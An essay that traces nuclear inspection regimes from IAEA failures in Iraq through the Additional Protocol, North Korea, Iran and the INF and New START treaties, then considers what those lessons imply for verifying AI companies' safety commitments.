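On 27 November 1990, while Iraqi troops were occupying Kuwait, the IAEA announced that it had carried out an inspection in Iraq and could account for all the material under its safeguards. A week later, British minister Douglas Hogg relayed this to a member of Parliament who had asked about inspections there (Hansard, 1990).

The announcement was accurate but covered very little. The inspectors had been visiting two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) says these took up not much more than a quarter of the site. Thorne, who led one of the post-war inspections, recalls that the press had speculated for years about secret work, but there was no hard information.

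After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons and authorised the IAEA to inspect any suspected site. Iraq's first declaration, on 18 April 1991, denied having any such material. When inspectors reached Tuwaitha in May, they found that someone had stripped the bombed buildings of equipment, burned records and scattered debris to hide what had gone on there. The site's size surprised Demetrius Perricos, who led the team. According to the Washington Institute, he said that Iraq had done most of its secret development work in a newer research area of Tuwaitha where safeguards inspectors had never been. In an account published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, an inspector recalled that this area was behind earth banks and that an aerial photograph revealed how big it was.

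The inspectors also visited Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory. They noticed that it had used far more electricity than such a factory would need. Soon after they left the country, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the Manhattan Project studied pictures of the Tarmiya buildings, and the discs turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium by a method the United States had abandoned decades earlier.

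In June a second team asked to see the equipment at a military camp. Iraqi officials kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team then arrived at another camp without warning. While guards refused to let them in, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment.

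Iraq finally declared three enrichment methods on 7 July. It also admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, some of it imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. In September, acting on intelligence, inspectors found documents in central Baghdad that described work on the bomb itself. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for three days to try to get the papers back.

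In November 1991 Hogg told Parliament that the IAEA's pre-war reports had shown no significant diversion of safeguarded material, but that Iraq had still got round the safeguards (Hansard, 1991). Both statements were true, because the inspectors had been checking whether that material was diverted, which was a much narrower question than the one people cared about.

Whether the IAEA had been complacent is harder to say. Governments had designed its checks to be narrow from the start, and trust in Iraq had not made them less frequent. Governments with spy satellites had also shared little of what they knew. But for years inspectors had visited a few buildings on a large site and accepted clean results there instead of finding out what the rest of the site was for. The agency could already ask for a special inspection if a country's information seemed inadequate, but it had not used this power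 to reach an undeclared site.

### Asking what a declaration leaves out

The IAEA's board approved the main reform, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. Each country that accepts it must declare all its nuclear activities, including research and manufacturing that may not involve nuclear material. This much wider declaration gives inspectors more to compare with what they see and what others tell them, so a country hiding a programme must make more false statements and keep them consistent.

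Inspectors can also ask to enter any building on a nuclear site, a rule that would have given them access to the rest of Tuwaitha. According to the IAEA, they must usually give at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours is enough if they are already inspecting the site. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* notes that, with a day's notice, the agency can also visit any location it specifies.

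At these places inspectors may take environmental samples. Wagman explains in *Life cycle of a sample* that an inspector wipes a surface with a cloth and sends the cloth for analysis. Microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium settle on walls and equipment and are very hard to clean away, so a laboratory can sometimes tell that someone enriched uranium in a room even after the machines are gone. This method would have been useful in Iraq's stripped buildings.

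The agency also began to systematically use satellite pictures, trade records, scientific papers and intelligence from governments. It could now start with a suspicion and look for a site, instead of checking a list of sites for discrepancies.

The IAEA claims that Iraq could not have done most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha if inspectors had already had these powers. That is probably right about Tuwaitha, but Iraq could have moved the work elsewhere. It could also have refused to sign the Protocol, which is voluntary, and the countries with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse. By October 2017, 148 countries had signed one, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017).

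The Protocol also forbids the IAEA from checking the wider declaration "mechanistically or systematically", as PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540* shows, and allows many of the new visits only selectively. This spares honest countries much disruption, but it means someone has to decide a visit is worthwhile, which is less likely if everyone trusts the country concerned. The ordinary inspections of declared material continue, though the IAEA makes fewer of them in countries where it has looked for undeclared activity and found no sign of it. This reduction is reasonable because it rests on evidence the agency gathered itself, but only if the agency keeps looking for undeclared activity.

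### North Korea and Iran

PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* traces the Protocol to inspectors' experiences in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. South Africa was the easy case because it wanted to show the world that it had dismantled its bombs. It opened its records and let the IAEA check years of production.

The IAEA used the new methods in North Korea before the Protocol existed. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite pictures showed two sites where it might have hidden the waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

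A few years earlier, the agency would probably have reported that the declared plutonium was all there. This time it caught North Korea's false declaration within about a year, but that did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the country's main plutonium facilities for eight years, then collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

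Iran at first declined to accept the Protocol. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran then applied the Protocol from 2003 to 2006, and again from 2016 to 2021 under its nuclear deal with the major powers, but never ratified it.

Foreign intelligence remained important even when inspectors had the extra powers. In January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs of nuclear records, according to FDD (2019), a think tank that campaigned against the deal. Over the next few years, inspectors followed up such leads at undeclared places and at three of them found particles of uranium that Iran had not declared. Inspectors used the leads to decide where to take samples, which gave them evidence that did not depend on trusting Israel.

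Inspections depend on access, and without a visit inspectors can confirm almost nothing about a site, even one that a state has declared. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of the planned visit, and the United States later joined the attack. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know 17 months later exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

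The agency has also lost track of uranium it used to measure. At a November 2026 board meeting, four Western governments complained that it had been unable to track Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). In the previous quarter, the only site the agency inspected in Iran was the Bushehr power plant, which the bombing had not damaged.

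Iran's ambassador blamed the attackers for the disruption and said that holding Iran responsible would confuse cause and effect, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The bombing did stop the planned visit, and attacks resumed in February 2026. But the four governments said no technical obstacle to inspections remained, and the IAEA's director says Iran is legally obliged to allow access.

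Governments showed little complacency about Iran's nuclear programme. They argued about it constantly, and losing access made them more suspicious. The case shows that strong inspection rights achieve little when a government refuses to honour them and nobody can make it comply without unacceptable consequences.

### A fixed number of inspections a year

The United States and the Soviet Union had no such director to appeal to, so each inspected the other. In December 1987 they agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The text of the agreement, the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, required each side to list its missiles and their locations and to update the list every six months. Inspectors checked the first lists in 1988. After that, each side could make short-notice visits to declared and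 formerly declared sites: 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and ten a year for the last five. That came to

3 × 20 + 5 × 15 + 5 × 10 = 185

visits for each side. Inspectors could also watch the gates of one missile factory in the other country around the clock.

Satellites covered the places inspectors could not visit. Neither country needed permission to photograph the other from space, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide weapons from them. For up to three years, each could also require the other to open the roofs over its long-range mobile missiles at one base and bring the missiles into the open within six hours, so that satellites could photograph them.

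The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991. The Soviet Union broke up that December, and relations between Washington and Moscow became friendlier than they had been for decades. Both sides kept the right to inspect for another ten years, even though the missiles were gone and the rivalry seemed to be over. Four of the Soviet successor states took an active part in the inspections.

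A quota helps in such periods because nobody has to justify using it. A country that demands a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is in effect accusing another of cheating. Missile inspections were routine, so asking for one insulted nobody. The United States had also set up an inspection agency, whose staff had jobs whether or not anyone suspected cheating that year. The quota was a right and not a duty, so a government could have left some visits unused. But it would have had to give up visits it was already entitled to, whereas a country without a quota would have had to request them in the first place.

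The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 it left the treaty. Even if inspections had continued, inspectors might not have found the new missile, because the quota covered only declared and formerly declared sites.

New START, which took effect in 2011, used a similar system for weapons that could reach the other country. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) explains how ten of these worked. When inspectors arrived at a base, the hosts briefed them on how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

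Ten missiles a year is a small sample. Suppose that inspectors choose at random and a tenth of a country's missiles carry more warheads than it has declared. The chance of finding at least one in a year is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If only one missile in a hundred has extra warheads, the chance of detection falls to about 10%. The inspections were therefore good at catching large-scale cheating but likely to miss a few extra warheads, which would have mattered much less militarily.

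### What the two sides lost when inspections stopped

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States and Russia made 18 inspection visits a year under the New START treaty (Dumbacher, 2026, *Nukes Without Limits?*). They paused inspections by mutual agreement in March 2020 and never resumed them. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt (Korda, 2023, *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*). In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data, but said it would still respect the treaty's limits. The United States stopped sending its own data soon afterwards.

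Russia had reported 1,549 warheads in the last data exchange, one fewer than the treaty allowed, so adding two would have broken the limit. American officials at first thought Russia had probably stayed under the limit, but the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) concludes that Russia may have exceeded it slightly for part of 2024. Officials remained highly confident that Russia had not gone far above it. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The State Department acknowledged that even inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty.

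Others suspect much more. Schneider (2026), of the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy, argues that Russia could have used the years without inspections to put many more warheads on its missiles. The State Department's confidence about 2024 is evidence against this, at least up to that year, but no American inspector has counted the warheads on a Russian missile since March 2020.

Michael Elliott, who represented the US military in the New START negotiations, told Dumbacher that without inspections, intelligence estimates will widen from a narrow figure to a range, and that commanders who must plan for the top of the range will probably ask for more weapons. Two countries that distrust each other therefore assume the worst when inspections stop, and arm accordingly. Complacency is a greater danger where the parties get on well, because the loss of an inspection then causes no alarm.

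New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits informally for another year. Donald Trump had called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump wanted a new and better treaty. Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

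That promise is now a voluntary commitment much like an AI company's. It is not binding, Russia can withdraw it at any time, and no inspector can check it. The mutual promise not to interfere with satellites has also lapsed. In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but inspectors cannot verify an agreement of that kind.

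New START's quota kept inspections going through nine years of worsening relations, including Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Both governments sensibly paused the visits in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Because inspections had already stopped, Russia could block them during the war in Ukraine simply by refusing to resume them.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Researchers have looked to nuclear inspections for ways to verify promises about AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) expects AI inspectors to face several of the same problems as nuclear inspectors. They would have to check companies as well as governments, protect sensitive information, deal with well-resourced cheats, and keep track of a country's entire stock of items with both harmless and dangerous uses. For AI, the obvious items are the specialised chips that train and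 run large models. The report also warns that governments are probably less willing to accept burdensome checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI has been a lower priority for their security. It expects this difference to shrink if the risks from AI become more pressing.

A more basic difference is what inspectors can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. There is no comparable way to establish that an AI system will not cause harm. Researchers are studying models' internal workings, but these methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

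This comparison is slightly unfair to AI, because nuclear inspectors cannot predict harm either. They can count the warheads on a missile but cannot tell whether anyone will launch it. An AI inspector could similarly count the chips in a data centre or the products running a safety filter. But New START limited the number of warheads, so counting them came close to checking the promise itself. An AI company promises to keep risk low, and counting chips or filters cannot show whether it has done so. Some of what matters most, such as whether managers listen to their safety staff, has no unit of measurement.

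The distinction between correctness and completeness applies much better to AI. A reviewer could have confirmed every statement Anthropic made about the filters on its public products and still missed the contractor platforms where the filters were off, much as inspectors in Iraq missed the rest of Tuwaitha. An equivalent of the Additional Protocol would let an inspector test any means of access to a company's models at short notice, including those the company had not listed.

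An inspector who arrives late may find less evidence at an AI developer than at a uranium enrichment plant. Enrichment leaves particles that are hard to remove, whereas a company that wanted to hide something could delete its records. Anthropic could search its contractors' conversations afterwards only because it had kept them.

Missile inspectors also had a clearer solution to the problem of secrecy. Negotiators agreed in advance that a cover could hide a warhead's shape but not the number of warheads, so inspectors always got the count they needed. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment of its research, there was no comparable figure that everyone agreed the public was entitled to see, and it is not obvious what that figure should be.

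Finally, the missile treaties were reciprocal. Each government let inspectors in partly so that it could send its own, and each had satellites as a backup. A member of the public has nothing comparable to offer an AI company in exchange for access. Rival developers can offer access to their own models, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but they agreed to a single exercise rather than a yearly quota.
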